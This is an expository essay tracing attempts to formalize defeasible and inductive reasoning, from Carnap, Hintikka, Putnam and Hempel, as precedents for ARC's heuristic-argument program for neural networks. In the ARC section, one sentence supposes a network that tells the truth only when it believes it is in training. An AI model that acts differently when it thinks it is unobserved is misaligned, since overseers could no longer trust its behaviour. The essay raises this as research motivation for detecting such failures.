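# Past attempts to formalize inductive and defeasible reasoning as precedents for heuristic arguments

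## What it means to formalize reasoning that can be overturned

Defeasible reasoning gives good grounds for a conclusion without guaranteeing it, so even someone who reasons well may have to withdraw the conclusion after learning more. Doctors reason this way when they diagnose from symptoms, as do judges when they apply a rule to the facts the two parties have presented. Aristotle discussed such reasoning in the *Topics*, but exact rules for it came much later, with Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic in the 1940s, the logics that artificial intelligence researchers devised from about 1980, and the probabilistic networks of the 1980s. Since 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on aligning future machine learning systems with human interests, has been looking for exact rules for what it calls heuristic arguments. These resemble mathematical proofs, except that a later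 argument can overturn their conclusions. ARC hopes to use them to explain and predict the behavior of neural networks, the programs behind current AI systems, from the numbers inside them.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* entry gives the example of someone who sees that the streets are wet and concludes that it has rained. She then remembers that the city cleans the streets today, notices that the rooftops are dry, and drops the conclusion. She made no mistake the first time, since wet streets on their own are good evidence of rain.

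Adding premises to a proof, by contrast, never invalidates it. From "every prime above 2 is odd" and "97 is a prime above 2" it follows that 97 is odd, and no further premise can change that. If a premise turns out to be false, the proof no longer gives a reason to believe its conclusion, but the step from premises to conclusion remains valid. Logicians call a logic monotonic if, whenever a conclusion *p* follows from a set of premises Γ, *p* also follows from Γ together with any other premises Δ (Robert Koons, *Defeasible Reasoning*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). In a nonmonotonic logic, adding a premise can remove a conclusion. Any logic that captures the reasoning about the wet streets has to be nonmonotonic.

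The two facts that changed her mind did so in different ways. The philosopher John Pollock called a fact a rebutting defeater if it gives a reason to believe the opposite of the conclusion, as the dry rooftops do. He called it an undercutting defeater if it gives a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the conclusion in this case. The street cleaning is an undercutting defeater because it takes away her evidence for rain, though it may still have rained. Some formalisms cannot express both kinds. For example, semantic inheritance networks, which are diagrams of what properties different kinds of things normally have, cannot express undercutting defeaters.

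### Deduction and induction

An inference is deductive if the truth of its premises guarantees the truth of its conclusion. An inductive inference goes from observed cases to unobserved ones, as when someone who has seen many white swans expects the next swan to be white. Induction is defeasible because the next swan may be black. Koons notes that recent writers often reserve the phrase "defeasible reasoning" for inferences from what normally happens and exclude induction, a restriction he calls to some extent artificial. The wider sense, which includes induction, is more useful here because Carnap's theory of induction met difficulties similar to those of the later logics.

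ARC's researchers draw the line between deduction and induction differently, and much of their project depends on where they draw it. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) consider how to estimate the fraction of inputs on which a circuit of logic gates returns 1 rather than 0. One method is to run the circuit on 1,000 random inputs. If it returns 1 every time, the fraction is almost certainly close to 1. They call this inductive, because we infer from the circuit's behavior that something in the circuit must produce it, without finding out what. The other method is to work forward through the wiring, gate by gate, to an estimate. They call this deductive because it goes from a definition to its consequences, as a proof does, even if some step relies on an assumption that later turns out to be false. An argument can therefore be both deductive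 and defeasible in their sense.

Inductive and deductive reasoners also draw different conclusions from the same observations. Suppose someone wants the sum of 2²⁵⁶ terms, checks 1,000 of them at random and finds that each equals 7. An inductive reasoner will estimate the whole sum at about 7 × 2²⁵⁶. A purely deductive reasoner corrects her estimate only for the 1,000 terms she checked, since she has found no reason why the others should resemble them. Christiano and colleagues concede that random sampling is often more convincing than a deductive argument, because it can't leave out a key consideration, but they object that it doesn't explain the answer. They also admit that they can't define this distinction formally. A ban on random sampling would not capture it, because a fixed list of random-looking inputs involves no chance and explains just as little.

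### A language, a rule and a test

Formalizing a kind of reasoning means replacing a person's judgment about what follows with definitions exact enough for a program to apply. This requires a language for writing premises and conclusions, a rule that determines which conclusions follow, and a way to test whether the rule is right.

Mathematical proof has a language, a rule, and a test. The language is a formal one, such as first-order logic. The rule is a proof verifier, a program that reads a statement and a purported proof and returns "proved", "refuted", or "no verdict". The test is whether the rules of inference ever lead from true premises to a false conclusion. Logicians can show that they never do, using a definition of truth that doesn't mention proofs.

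Rules for defeasible reasoning are harder to state than rules for deductive proof. A proof verifier can check a proof without considering anything else that is known. A rule for inferring rain from wet streets has to depend on all the available premises, because the inference fails if they include street cleaning. If the premises don't mention street cleaning, the rule applies a default, which is an assumption that the reasoner makes when nothing she knows counts against it. When defaults conflict, some formalisms return several incompatible sets of beliefs, called extensions, instead of one.

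A rule for defeasible reasoning is hard to test because even a good rule sometimes leads to a false conclusion, so one false conclusion does not refute it. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn argued that Pollock's system could appeal only to ad hoc intuitions about how a reasonable person would respond to particular situations. He compared it with the early days of modal logic, the logic of necessity and possibility, when C. I. Lewis proposed several lists of axioms but had no theory of meaning to show which list was correct. Saul Kripke and Stig Kanger later supplied such a theory. Koons, who reports Spohn's complaint in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thinks it applies equally to several other theories, including default logic. The lack of an agreed test may be one reason the field still has so many rival systems. Straßer (2025), in *Nonmonotonic Logic*, sorts them under three methodologies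 and describes an "apparent lack of unification", though he also shows how to translate between the three.

### The probability that the formalisms use

Many of these formalisms attach numbers to conclusions. A made-up record of 100 days in one street is enough to introduce the ideas they use.

| | Street cleaned | Street not cleaned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 2 | 23 | 25 |
| No rain | 6 | 69 | 75 |
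| Total | 8 | 92 | 100 |

The street is wet whenever it has rained or the city has cleaned it, which is 31 days out of 100. The probability of rain on a day picked at random is 25/100, or 0.25. The conditional probability of rain given a wet street, written P(rain | wet), is the share of wet days that were rainy, which is 25/31, or about 0.81. In general, P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B).

The reasoner then learns that the city cleaned the street that day. Of the 8 cleaned days, all of them wet, 2 had rain, so P(rain | wet and cleaned) = 2/8 = 0.25, the same as the probability of rain on an ordinary day. Learning about the cleaning cancels the evidence from the wet street, as an undercutting defeater should. If she also learned that the rooftops were dry, the probability would fall to zero. P(rain | wet) is still 0.81, but it is no longer the relevant probability.

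Two events are independent if learning that one has happened does not change the probability of the other. Rain and cleaning are independent in this record, since it rained on 25 percent of all days and on 25 percent of the cleaned ones. Equivalently, the probability of both equals the product of their separate probabilities, which here is 0.25 × 0.08 = 0.02. Independent events can become dependent once something else is known. Among wet days, rain and cleaning are strongly dependent, because if the city did not clean the street, it must have rained.

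Two events can also become independent once something else is known. Suppose the city cleans a second street across town equally often but on a separate schedule. Each street is wet on 31 percent of days. If wetness in one were independent of wetness in the other, both would be wet on about 10 percent of days (0.31 × 0.31). Both are actually wet on about 25 percent of days, because the same rain falls on both. On days without rain, however, each street has an 8 percent chance of being wet (6 days in 75), and learning that one is wet leaves the other at 8 percent. The two streets are conditionally independent given the weather, meaning that once the weather is known, learning whether one is wet does not change the probability that the other is.

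The expected value of a quantity, written E[X], is its average over all cases, weighted by probability. Let X be 1 if the first street is wet and 0 if it is dry, and define Y the same way for the second. Then E[X] = E[Y] = 0.31, and the expected number of wet streets is 0.62, because expected values add whether or not the quantities are independent. They multiply when the quantities are independent, but may not otherwise. Here E[XY], the probability that both streets are wet, is about 0.25, while E[X]E[Y] is about 0.10. ARC's central default, the presumption of independence, is to treat E[XY] and E[X]E[Y] as equal until someone points out a connection between X and Y.

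### Neural networks and what ARC wants from them

A neural network is a function that a computer evaluates in layers. The input is a list of numbers. Each unit in the first layer multiplies those numbers by its own weights, adds up the products, usually with a constant, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. Each later layer does the same to the previous layer's results, up to the output. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are good. To ask what a network does on average, we must also choose a distribution over inputs, which specifies how often each input occurs. ARC has mostly used random bits or Gaussian (bell-curve) noise.

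A very small network shows how a default assumption can be used and then overturned. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. Its two hidden units compute h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(−x₁ − x₂), and its output is ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 2). Each hidden value is 2 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. Someone who knows only this about the hidden values and presumes they are independent will expect both to be 2 in one case out of 16. The output is 2 in that case and 0 in every other, so she estimates an expected output of 1/8. But h₁ is positive only if x₁ + x₂ is positive, and h₂ only if x₁ + x₂ is negative. They are never positive together, so the expected output is exactly 0. She can find this out by rereading the weights, without running the network.

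ARC wants to formalize this kind of reasoning for neural networks too large for anyone to read. It hopes to build a heuristic estimator, an efficient program that takes a quantity such as a network's expected output, together with arguments about the network's structure, and returns a best guess. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) illustrates the intended use with a detector that flags an AI system's output as catastrophic only if three conditions all hold. If each holds one time in a million and the three are independent, the probability of catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸, and random testing would need about 10¹⁸ runs to measure it. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that proof is too strict for large networks, because a proof has to bound every way the parts might interact, including interactions incidental to the behavior in question. A heuristic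 argument assumes no interaction until someone points one out. Paul Christiano, who leads ARC, writes in *Returning to ARC* that an explanation of why a network does well in training could also predict when it will stop doing well, for instance because it tells the truth only when it believes it is in training.

Earlier formalisms are a fair comparison because their inventors also needed a definite answer from partial knowledge and a principled way to change that answer later. Researchers in this area have overlooked earlier work before. Pollock, in an article also called *Defeasible Reasoning*, recalls that artificial intelligence researchers rediscovered the concept around 1980 without knowing the philosophical literature on it. Christiano and colleagues use the word "defeasible" throughout, but their section on related work doesn't discuss nonmonotonic logic or Carnap. It covers random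 models in number theory, interactive proofs and probabilities for logical sentences.

### Four questions for every formalism

The street record, with one part missing, can be used to set out the terms of comparison. Suppose the city recorded rain on 25 days out of 100 and street cleaning on 8, but not how many days had both, and someone wants to know that number.

Formalisms differ in what they take as input. In this case the input is two frequencies. Elsewhere it may be a list of rules with exceptions, a graph of causes, a sentence of arithmetic, or the weights of a network. The choice matters because anything the input language cannot express can never count as a reason to revise a conclusion.

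The two frequencies are compatible with any answer from 0 to 8. Assuming independence by default gives 2. If the reasoner then learns that the city never sends out its cleaning trucks in the rain, the answer becomes 0.

Postulates constrain the default by setting conditions that every acceptable set of answers must meet. One is that the counts in the table must add up, so a reasoner who says that 2 days had both must also say that 23 had rain alone. Another plausible postulate is that an irrelevant fact, such as the color of the trucks, should not change the answers. Such postulates rule out incoherent answers but rarely determine a single one. For example, answers of 0, 2 and 8 can each be part of a table that adds up.

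People could check an answer about the street by going back and counting. Many of the formalisms had no such record to check against, so their inventors relied on their own sense of what a sensible person would conclude about a handful of examples. That test is weak and easy to cheat on, since a rule with the expected answers written into it passes any fixed list. Christiano and colleagues therefore propose to judge a candidate on examples that its designers have not seen. With a neural network, anyone can usually check an estimate by running the network on sampled inputs and comparing the average with the estimate. This check fails for events as rare as the one-in-10¹⁸ catastrophe, which are also the ones for which ARC most wants an estimate.

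## Carnap's inductive logic

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap worked on a logic of induction from 1942 until his death in 1970. He presented his first full system in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950). It uses a confirmation function c(h,e), whose value, from 0 to 1, measures how strongly evidence e supports hypothesis h. Carnap wanted logic alone to determine this value, just as it determines whether e entails h. Two people who disagreed about how strongly the same evidence supports a hypothesis would then be able to settle the matter by calculation.

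Carnap's short outline of his system, *On Inductive Logic* (1945), separates the degree of confirmation c(h,e) from the probability that statisticians measure. We find out how often it rains in a street by counting days, but c(h,e) depends only on what the sentences h and e mean, so no observation can show its value to be wrong. Someone who learns new evidence e′ moves from c(h,e) to c(h, e and e′), as in the move from P(rain | wet) to P(rain | wet and cleaned). Carnap required this because he wanted people to use all the relevant evidence they have. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, he counted this requirement as part of the method for applying inductive logic rather than of the logic itself.

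### Weighing the possible states of the world

Suppose a language has names for three swans, a, b and c, and one predicate, F, for "is white". A state description specifies whether each swan is F, so there are eight of them. A structure description specifies only how many swans are F, so there are four.

| State description | Number of Fs | Weight under m† | Weight under m* |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b and c are F | 3 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
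| only a and b are F | 2 | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| only a and c are F | 2 | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| only b and c are F | 2 | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| only a is F | 1 | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| only b is F | 1 | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| only c is F | 1 | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| none is F | 0 | 1/8 | 1/4 |

The range of a sentence is the set of state descriptions in which it is true. If e entails h, the whole range of e lies inside the range of h. Carnap extended this to partial entailment by taking c(h,e) to be the share of e's range that also lies in h's range. To measure that share, he gave every state description a weight m, with the weights adding up to 1, so that c(h,e) = m(h and e) / m(e). The value of c(h,e) therefore depends on the choice of weights.

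Carnap narrowed down the possible weightings of state descriptions in stages. He first required every weight to be positive, so that no possibility is excluded in advance. The usual theorems of probability then hold, but they determine hardly any values of c except 0 and 1. He then required symmetry, meaning that state descriptions which differ only in which individuals are F get the same weight. If the evidence mentions only two swans, for example, it gives no more reason to expect a third swan to be white than a fourth. Carnap thought the reasons for symmetry compelling, and noted that earlier writers on probability had assumed it without stating it.

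Symmetry still allows both columns of weights in the table. The measure m† (m-dagger) gives every state description the same weight. Suppose a and b are observed to be white. Two state descriptions fit this evidence, and c is white in one of them, so the probability that c is white is (1/8) / (2/8) = 1/2. That was also the probability before anyone had looked at a swan. Carnap calculates that after 100 observed individuals the probability for the next one is 1/2, whether all 100 had the property or none did. Past experience would never affect the expectations of someone who used m†. Carnap believed that Ludwig Wittgenstein's definition of probability in the *Tractatus* amounted to this measure.

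Under m†, each swan's color is independent of every other's, so observing some swans teaches a reasoner nothing about the rest. Christiano and colleagues' purely deductive reasoner likewise learns nothing about the rest of a sum from the terms she has checked. ARC accepts this consequence of the presumption of independence because its reasoner can learn about the remaining terms from their definition. Carnap's reasoner has only observations to go on, so she cannot accept a measure that prevents her from learning from them.

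The measure m* gives each structure description the same weight, here 1/4, and divides it equally among the state descriptions that fit it. After two white swans, the probability that the third is white is (1/4) / (1/4 + 1/12) = 3/4. The reasoner now learns from experience because m* favors uniform worlds from the start. The state in which all three swans are white has three times the weight of any state with exactly one non-white swan. Carnap offered this bias in place of the old metaphysical principle that nature is uniform.

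The two measures give different answers to the same question, though each treats some set of possibilities as equally likely because there is no reason to do otherwise. The principle of indifference allows this step, but Carnap had already given up that principle because it leads to contradictions. He conceded that nothing in the definition of c*, the confirmation function based on m*, justifies choosing it, and that only its consequences could.

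Carnap therefore checked c* against what scientists and ordinary people accept as good inductive reasoning. Suppose b and c are both F, and we learn that b is also G. Under c* the probability that c is G rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and Carnap was content that analogy usually counts for little. A hundred experiments on six metals should also support the law that metals expand when heated more strongly than a hundred on iron alone. Ernest Nagel had doubted that any numerical measure could give more weight to varied evidence, and Carnap showed that c* does. These checks have some value, but they compare c* with the judgments it was meant to make exact. They can rule out m†, but they can't show that c* is the only function that passes.

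### The continuum of 1952

With one predicate F, if n_F of n observed individuals are F, c* gives the next one probability (n_F + 1)/(n + 2) of being F. Pierre-Simon Laplace had used this rule for every property, which is inconsistent. Before any observation, it gives probability 1/2 to "F and G", to "F and not G", and to F, although the first two should add up to the third. Carnap avoided this by counting kinds of individuals. Two predicates define four kinds, and "F and G" covers one of them, so its initial probability is 1/4.

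The repair makes predictions depend on the vocabulary. If 6 of 10 observed individuals are F, the next is F with probability 7/12 in a language with F alone and 8/14 in a language that also has G, even if no one has observed anything about G. Nelson Goodman's predicate "grue", which mixes color with time of observation, raises a sharper form of the same problem.

Two years after the book, in *The Continuum of Inductive Methods* (1952), Carnap replaced c* with a whole family of functions. If there are k kinds of individual, the probability that the next one is of kind F is

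(n_F + λ/k) / (n + λ).

This is a weighted average of the observed frequency, n_F/n, and the initial probability, 1/k. The number λ determines how much the initial probability counts. *Decision Principles to justify Carnap's Updating Method and to Suggest Corrections* (2013) interprets it as the number of observations that the initial probability is worth. With k = 2, the rule gives these probabilities that the next individual is F:

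| λ | 2 of 2 were F | 8 of 10 were F | 80 of 100 were F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 (the same as c*) | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| infinite (the same as m†) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

When λ = 0, the reasoner adopts the observed frequency, so after three white swans she is certain that the fourth will be white. Carnap called that hardly acceptable. When λ is infinite, she never learns from what she observes. For values in between, everyone who sees enough swans ends up close to the observed frequency, and λ affects only how many swans that takes.

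The British logician W. E. Johnson reached the same formula first. Paris and Vencovská, in *Pure Inductive Logic* (2015), credit his posthumous 1932 paper with deriving it from stated principles. The main one is that the probability that the next individual is of a certain kind depends only on how many individuals we have seen and how many of them were of that kind. Anyone who accepts the principles must accept the formula, but the principles don't determine the value of λ.

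No argument from logic has settled the value of λ. A small λ works well if most swans are the same color and a large one if the colors are evenly mixed, and we can't learn from logic which is the case. Carnap pointed out in 1950 that for any two inductive methods there are possible worlds in which the first does better. In 1952 he compared an inductive method to a car, which its owner replaces when she finds one she likes better. The decision-theoretic work of 2013 proves that people whose choices meet certain conditions update by Carnap's formula, and that each person's preferences determine her λ. Her λ therefore depends on her, whereas Carnap had set out to find a number independent of what anyone thinks.

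### Laws with probability zero

A measure that favors uniform worlds might seem well suited to confirming laws, but c* confirms them very poorly. In a population of N swans there are N + 1 structure descriptions, and "all swans are white" is one of them, so its weight under m* is 1/(N + 1). By the same count, the probability that n given swans are all white is 1/(n + 1). After n white swans and no others, the confirmation of the law is therefore

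c*(all are F, n are F) = (n + 1)/(N + 1).

With n = 2 and N = 3 this is the 3/4 found above. After 1,000 white swans in a population of a million it is about 0.001, and it tends to 0 as N grows. In an infinite population, no finite number of white swans raises the law's probability above zero. This holds for any λ above 0, because the chance that the next swan is an exception shrinks so slowly as white swans accumulate that an exception among infinitely many swans still has probability 1. Setting λ = 0 doesn't help either, because the law then becomes certain after a single white swan.

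Carnap replied that we can rely on a law without the law itself being probable. An engineer who calls a law of mechanics reliable is counting on it to hold for her own bridge, not at every point of space and time. Carnap therefore measured a law's reliability by its instance confirmation, the probability that the next case obeys it. After 1,000 swans, all of them white, the instance confirmation of "all swans are white" is 1,001/1,002.

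The reply works for one bridge, but Carnap extended it to all the bridges that engineers will build in the next thousand years, where c* is much less reassuring. After 1,000 successes and no failures, the formula above gives only about an even chance (1,001/2,001) that the next 1,000 cases will all succeed, and few engineers would accept that as an account of their confidence in mechanics.

In 1966 the Finnish logician Jaakko Hintikka published a repair. He first assigned probabilities to statements about which kinds of individual exist. With one predicate, such as "white" applied to swans, there are three: all swans are white, none are, or some are and some aren't. Because a law gets its initial probability directly in this step, that probability doesn't shrink as the population grows. In the simplest version each statement gets 1/3, and the reasoner applies the c* rule within the mixed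 case. The first white swan rules out "no swans are white". In an infinite population, n white swans in a row have probability 1 under the law and 1/(n + 1) in the mixed case, so the law's probability after seeing them is (n + 1)/(n + 2). This is 3/4 after two swans and tends to 1.

Hintikka's full system has a second parameter, α, which sets how skeptical the reasoner initially is of laws. With one predicate and λ = 2, the law that all swans are white reaches probability 1/2 after α white swans have been observed. As α goes to infinity, the system approaches Carnap's. The repair works because Hintikka gave laws a positive prior probability, but logic does not determine the value of α or λ.

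### Putnam's diagonal argument

Hilary Putnam, in *'Degree of confirmation' and inductive logic* (1963, reprinted in 1979), set out to prove that no definition of degree of confirmation could be adequate. He thought of a confirmation function as the design of a learning machine that receives observations and predicts the next one. He argued that an adequate function must meet two conditions. First, if individuals come in a fixed order, x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on, and the Fs among them follow any pattern that a program could generate, then after enough cases the function must always give the correct next observation a probability above 1/2. Second, a program must be able to compute the function, since otherwise no one could follow it as a method.

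No function meets both conditions. Given any computable confirmation function, we can build a sequence one individual at a time. If the function gives a probability above 1/2 that the next individual is F, taking the earlier ones as evidence, we make that individual not F. Otherwise we make it F. A program can generate this sequence because a program can compute the function, but the function never gives the actual next outcome a probability above 1/2.

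The construction produces a sequence that alternates forever between white and non-white swans when applied to c*. The first swan has probability 1/2 of being white, so we make it white. The probability for the second is then 2/3, so we make it not white. The probability for the third is 1/2 again, so we make it white, and for the fourth it is 3/5, so we make it not white. The pattern is easy to notice after a dozen swans, but predictions by c* never reflect it, because symmetry makes c* depend on how many swans were white and ignore their order. We could write a function that looks for alternation, but the same construction would yield a different sequence that defeats it.

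Carnap replied that the difficulty didn't arise for his published systems because they didn't assume an ordered domain. He also saw no need to learn every computable pattern. One of Putnam's examples was a law on which the individuals at prime-numbered positions are red, which Carnap said no physicist would seriously consider. He would allow only laws of finite span, in which each individual's properties depend on those of a fixed number of individuals just before it.

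His first answer avoids the problem by giving c* less information. Alternation is itself a law of finite span, so by Carnap's standard a system for ordered individuals ought to learn it. The second answer is stronger, because a program can list all the exceptionless laws of finite span, and a computable function that spreads its initial probability over the list will learn whichever one is true. Putnam's construction still defeats this function, but only with a sequence that follows none of the listed laws. The dispute is therefore about which patterns a good reasoner must be able to find, and Putnam's proof doesn't settle that.

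Putnam also claimed that scientists escape the problem because they propose hypotheses and use the first one that fits all the data so far. If anyone ever proposes the true hypothesis, they will eventually settle on it. *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* (Sterkenburg 2018) builds on an earlier criticism by Kevin Kelly and colleagues to argue that Putnam's argument counts against this method as much as against Carnap's. The method depends on a supply of hypotheses from outside, and no program can list all the computable ones. If the supply is part of the method, the method either misses some pattern or is not computable. A confirmation function can also draw on a supply of hypotheses, by spreading its initial probability over them, and it too will learn the true one if it is among them.

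Building on Carnap's work, Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964 to predict a sequence by weighing all the computer programs that could have produced it. Leonid Levin's 1970 version of the idea yields a measure that does learn every computable pattern. The measure isn't computable, but a program can approximate the probability of any given sequence with estimates that never decrease and converge to the true value. Some have hoped that the measure is therefore at least as good as any other method that programs can approximate in this way.

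Sterkenburg shows where this hope fails. A prediction is a conditional probability, the ratio of two of the measure's values. Approximating both values from below doesn't approximate their ratio from below, so the measure's predictions don't belong to the class in which it was supposed to be the best. Putnam's construction also shows that no method in that class can be the best. If we weaken the notion of approximation enough to admit these predictions, the wider class also has no best member. Logical induction, a later method for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical sentences, is designed for the more modest goal of withstanding every betting strategy that runs in a limited amount of time.

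### After the search for a single function

Carnap never claimed that c* was the only acceptable confirmation function, and the 1950 preface presents it mainly as a concrete example. He later accepted more and more functions. The systems published after his death also take account of similarity. Colors, for instance, have positions in a space, so observing one shade can raise the probability of a neighboring shade. *The Problem of Analogical Inference in Inductive Logic* (2016) points out that Carnap's treatment of symmetry as a requirement of rationality limits how inductive logic can include such effects. Carnap's student Richard Jeffrey went further and accepted any coherent assignment of probabilities as rational. Carnap kept the symmetry requirement to the end, but only for a reasoner's probabilities before any evidence, and he agreed that an actual person's beliefs may reasonably violate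 it.

Jeff Paris, Alena Vencovská and their colleagues have continued the program as a branch of mathematics called pure inductive logic, a name taken from Carnap. They imagine an agent who knows nothing about the world and must assign a probability to every sentence of a formal language, and they ask which assignments satisfy which principles of rationality. Some attractive principles conflict, so no assignment satisfies them all. They have also extended Carnap's results to relations such as "is heavier than", which he could not do in 1945 because no one knew how to count the structure descriptions in such a language. The model for this work is still Johnson's theorem, which starts from a short list of principles and derives the exact family of functions that satisfy them. Each reader has to judge whether the principles are rational, as Carnap judged c* by its consequences.

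## Hempel's statistical explanation and the requirement of maximal specificity

Carl Hempel, a philosopher of science who drew on Carnap's work, asked how to explain an event that we already know has happened, whereas Carnap had asked how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis that may be false. Hempel held that an explanation is an argument showing that the event was to be expected. In the simplest cases the argument is deductive. For example, a crystal of rock salt turned a flame yellow because it is a sodium salt and all sodium salts turn flames yellow. But many laws hold only in most cases, and *Deductive-Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation* (Hempel 1962) added a second, inductive kind of explanation that uses such laws. Hempel developed it at length in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965).

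His example is a patient, John Jones, who has a streptococcus infection, takes penicillin and recovers. The explanation has two premises:

- Statistical law: almost all patients with a streptococcus infection who take penicillin recover quickly.
- Particular fact: Jones had a streptococcus infection and took penicillin.

Together they make it highly probable that Jones recovered quickly. Hempel called this an inductive-statistical explanation. He required the probability to be close to 1 but thought any exact minimum, such as 0.8, would be arbitrary.

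The probability in a statistical explanation measures how strongly the premises support the conclusion. From "all men are mortal" and "Socrates is a man" we can conclude that Socrates is mortal, and then assert this without mentioning the premises. We can't do this with "Jones almost certainly recovered", which Hempel considered neither true nor false until someone specifies the evidence. He took the probability to be logical probability in Carnap's sense. If e states that a proportion r of Fs are G and that b is an F, and h states that b is G, then c(h,e) should equal r. Hempel had to assume this value, because Carnap's published systems could not yet express statistical laws.

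### Two arguments about one patient

The following invented figures for 2,000 streptococcus patients show what goes wrong.

| Strain and treatment | Patients | Quick recoveries | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary strain, penicillin | 900 | 890 | 0.99 |
| Resistant strain, penicillin | 100 | 10 | 0.10 |
| Ordinary strain, no penicillin | 900 | 90 | 0.10 |
| Resistant strain, no penicillin | 100 | 10 | 0.10 |

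Of the 1,000 patients who took penicillin, 900 recovered quickly, so the argument gives Jones's quick recovery a probability of 0.90. But suppose Jones had a penicillin-resistant strain of streptococcus. Of the 100 patients who had that strain and took penicillin, 90 did not recover quickly. A second argument of the same form, also with true premises, then gives probability 0.90 to the conclusion that Jones did not recover quickly.

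The two arguments put Jones in different reference classes. A reference class is the group in which someone uses the known frequency of an outcome to assign a probability to a single case. Hempel called such rival arguments the ambiguity of statistical explanation. Deductive explanations are never ambiguous in this way, since two sets of true premises can't entail contradictory conclusions.

Hempel came to require that an explained event be one we accept as having occurred, so we can dismiss an argument if the event it predicts did not happen. He thought the main problem of ambiguity remained, because we could still say that if Jones had not recovered, we would have been able to explain that just as well. If an argument shows why an event was to be expected, there should not be an equally good argument that it was not.

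### The requirement of maximal specificity

In 1962 Hempel treated his rule as a rough substitute for Carnap's advice to use all the relevant evidence, but he withdrew that view in *Maximal Specificity and Lawlikeness in Probabilistic Explanation* (1968). Total evidence determines how confident we should be that Jones recovered, whereas an explanation should show why we could have expected him to recover. Our total evidence usually includes the fact that he recovered, and on that evidence the probability of his recovery is 1.

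Hempel's rule refers to K, the set of all statements that scientists accept at a given time. He assumed that K is consistent and contains everything that follows logically from its members. Someone proposes to explain why b is G by pointing out that b is F and that a proportion r of Fs are G. The 1965 requirement of maximal specificity accepts this explanation only under the following condition:

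- For every subclass F₁ of F to which b belongs according to K, K also contains a statement of the probability of G within F₁, and that probability equals r. The only exceptions are probabilities that follow from the theory of probability alone.

Without the exceptions, no one could explain anything they knew to have happened. Jones, for example, belongs to the class of treated patients who recovered, and in that class the probability of recovery is trivially 1.

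If K contains only Jones's infection, his penicillin treatment and the recovery rate of 0.90, the explanation of his recovery is acceptable. If scientists then learn that he had the resistant strain, the explanation is no longer acceptable, because K now includes his membership in a subclass where the probability of recovery is 0.10. If he recovered anyway, K contains no explanation of his recovery. If they also learn that he took a second antibiotic that cures 95 percent of resistant infections, they can explain his recovery again.

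Scientists sometimes know that certain facts about a case don't affect the probability. Radon has a half-life of 3.82 days, so 10 milligrams of it will almost certainly decay to between 2.4 and 2.6 milligrams in 7.64 days. The sample's temperature, pressure and age put it in narrower classes, but the theory of radioactive decay implies the same probability in all of them. The explanation can still fail. If someone measured 2.7 milligrams an hour before the end, a final amount between 2.4 and 2.6 milligrams was not to be expected.

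Medicine has no such theory. The philosopher Gerald Massey objected that the 1965 rule required K to contain an unreasonable number of laws. If K records that Jones owns a bicycle, for example, it must also contain the recovery rate of treated patients who own bicycles. Hempel's 1968 version drops this demand. A description of Jones now counts as relevant only if K contains a law giving the probability of recovery for people who fit it, and if the description doesn't itself entail that he recovered or that he did not. An explanation with probability r must then pass two checks:

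- Combine as many relevant descriptions as possible without settling by logic whether Jones recovered. K must contain a law that gives probability r for the combined description.
- Every relevant description that is narrower than the one in the explanation must also have probability r.

Scientists can now ignore the bicycle, since no one has recorded its effect. The 1965 rule required them to know that a feature made no difference, whereas the 1968 rule lets them assume so by default until they have statistics on it. ARC's presumption of independence is a default of the same kind. But Hempel's default does not extend to combinations of relevant features. Suppose K contains one recovery rate for treated patients with a resistant strain and another for treated patients with weak hearts, and Jones has both conditions. If K has no rate for treated patients with both, the 1968 rule allows no explanation,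 whereas a heuristic estimator would have to return a best guess.

Hempel also changed the rule because its first version allowed two conflicting explanations to satisfy it. He had argued in 1965 that this was impossible, because within the overlap of their two reference classes the event and its absence would both have a probability close to 1, and the two must add up to 1. Richard Grandy found a counterexample. Suppose there are 910 objects, of which 90 are G, 10 are F but not G, and 810 are neither. Of the 100 that are F or G, 90 percent are G. Of the 900 that are G or not F, 90 percent are not G. An object that belongs to both groups must be G, and the probability that a G is G is 1 by probability theory alone, so the rule's exception for such probabilities applies. Both arguments therefore pass, although one of them supposedly explains why the object is not G. Both fail the 1968 version,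 because each group counts as a relevant description and the two give different probabilities for G.

Coffa (1974), in *Hempel's Ambiguity*, noted that the new proof also has a gap. The proof assumes that there is always a most specific combination of relevant descriptions, but one can construct a K for which there is none.

Other critics invented artificial classes. Ryszard Wójcicki considered the class of people who either have a condition that makes recovery very unlikely or are Jones. Adding one person hardly changes the frequency in the class, so the 1965 rule would favor the argument that a healthy Jones will probably not recover. Hempel answered that laws can't use descriptions that apply to a named individual by logic alone, or that logic limits to finitely many cases. He admitted that this was not enough and gave the example of a "fleagaroo jump", which is a flea's jump if someone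 examines it before the year 2000 and a kangaroo's jump otherwise. The term meets both conditions, but no number of short flea jumps would support a law that fleagaroo jumps are short. Goodman's "grue" had raised the same difficulty for Carnap, and Hempel had no general rule for excluding such terms either.

### Explanation relative to a state of knowledge

A deductive explanation is true if its premises are true, whether or not anyone knows them. Hempel concluded that statistical explanations have no corresponding notion of truth. The penicillin explanation is acceptable relative to one K and unacceptable relative to another. He called this the epistemic relativity of statistical explanation.

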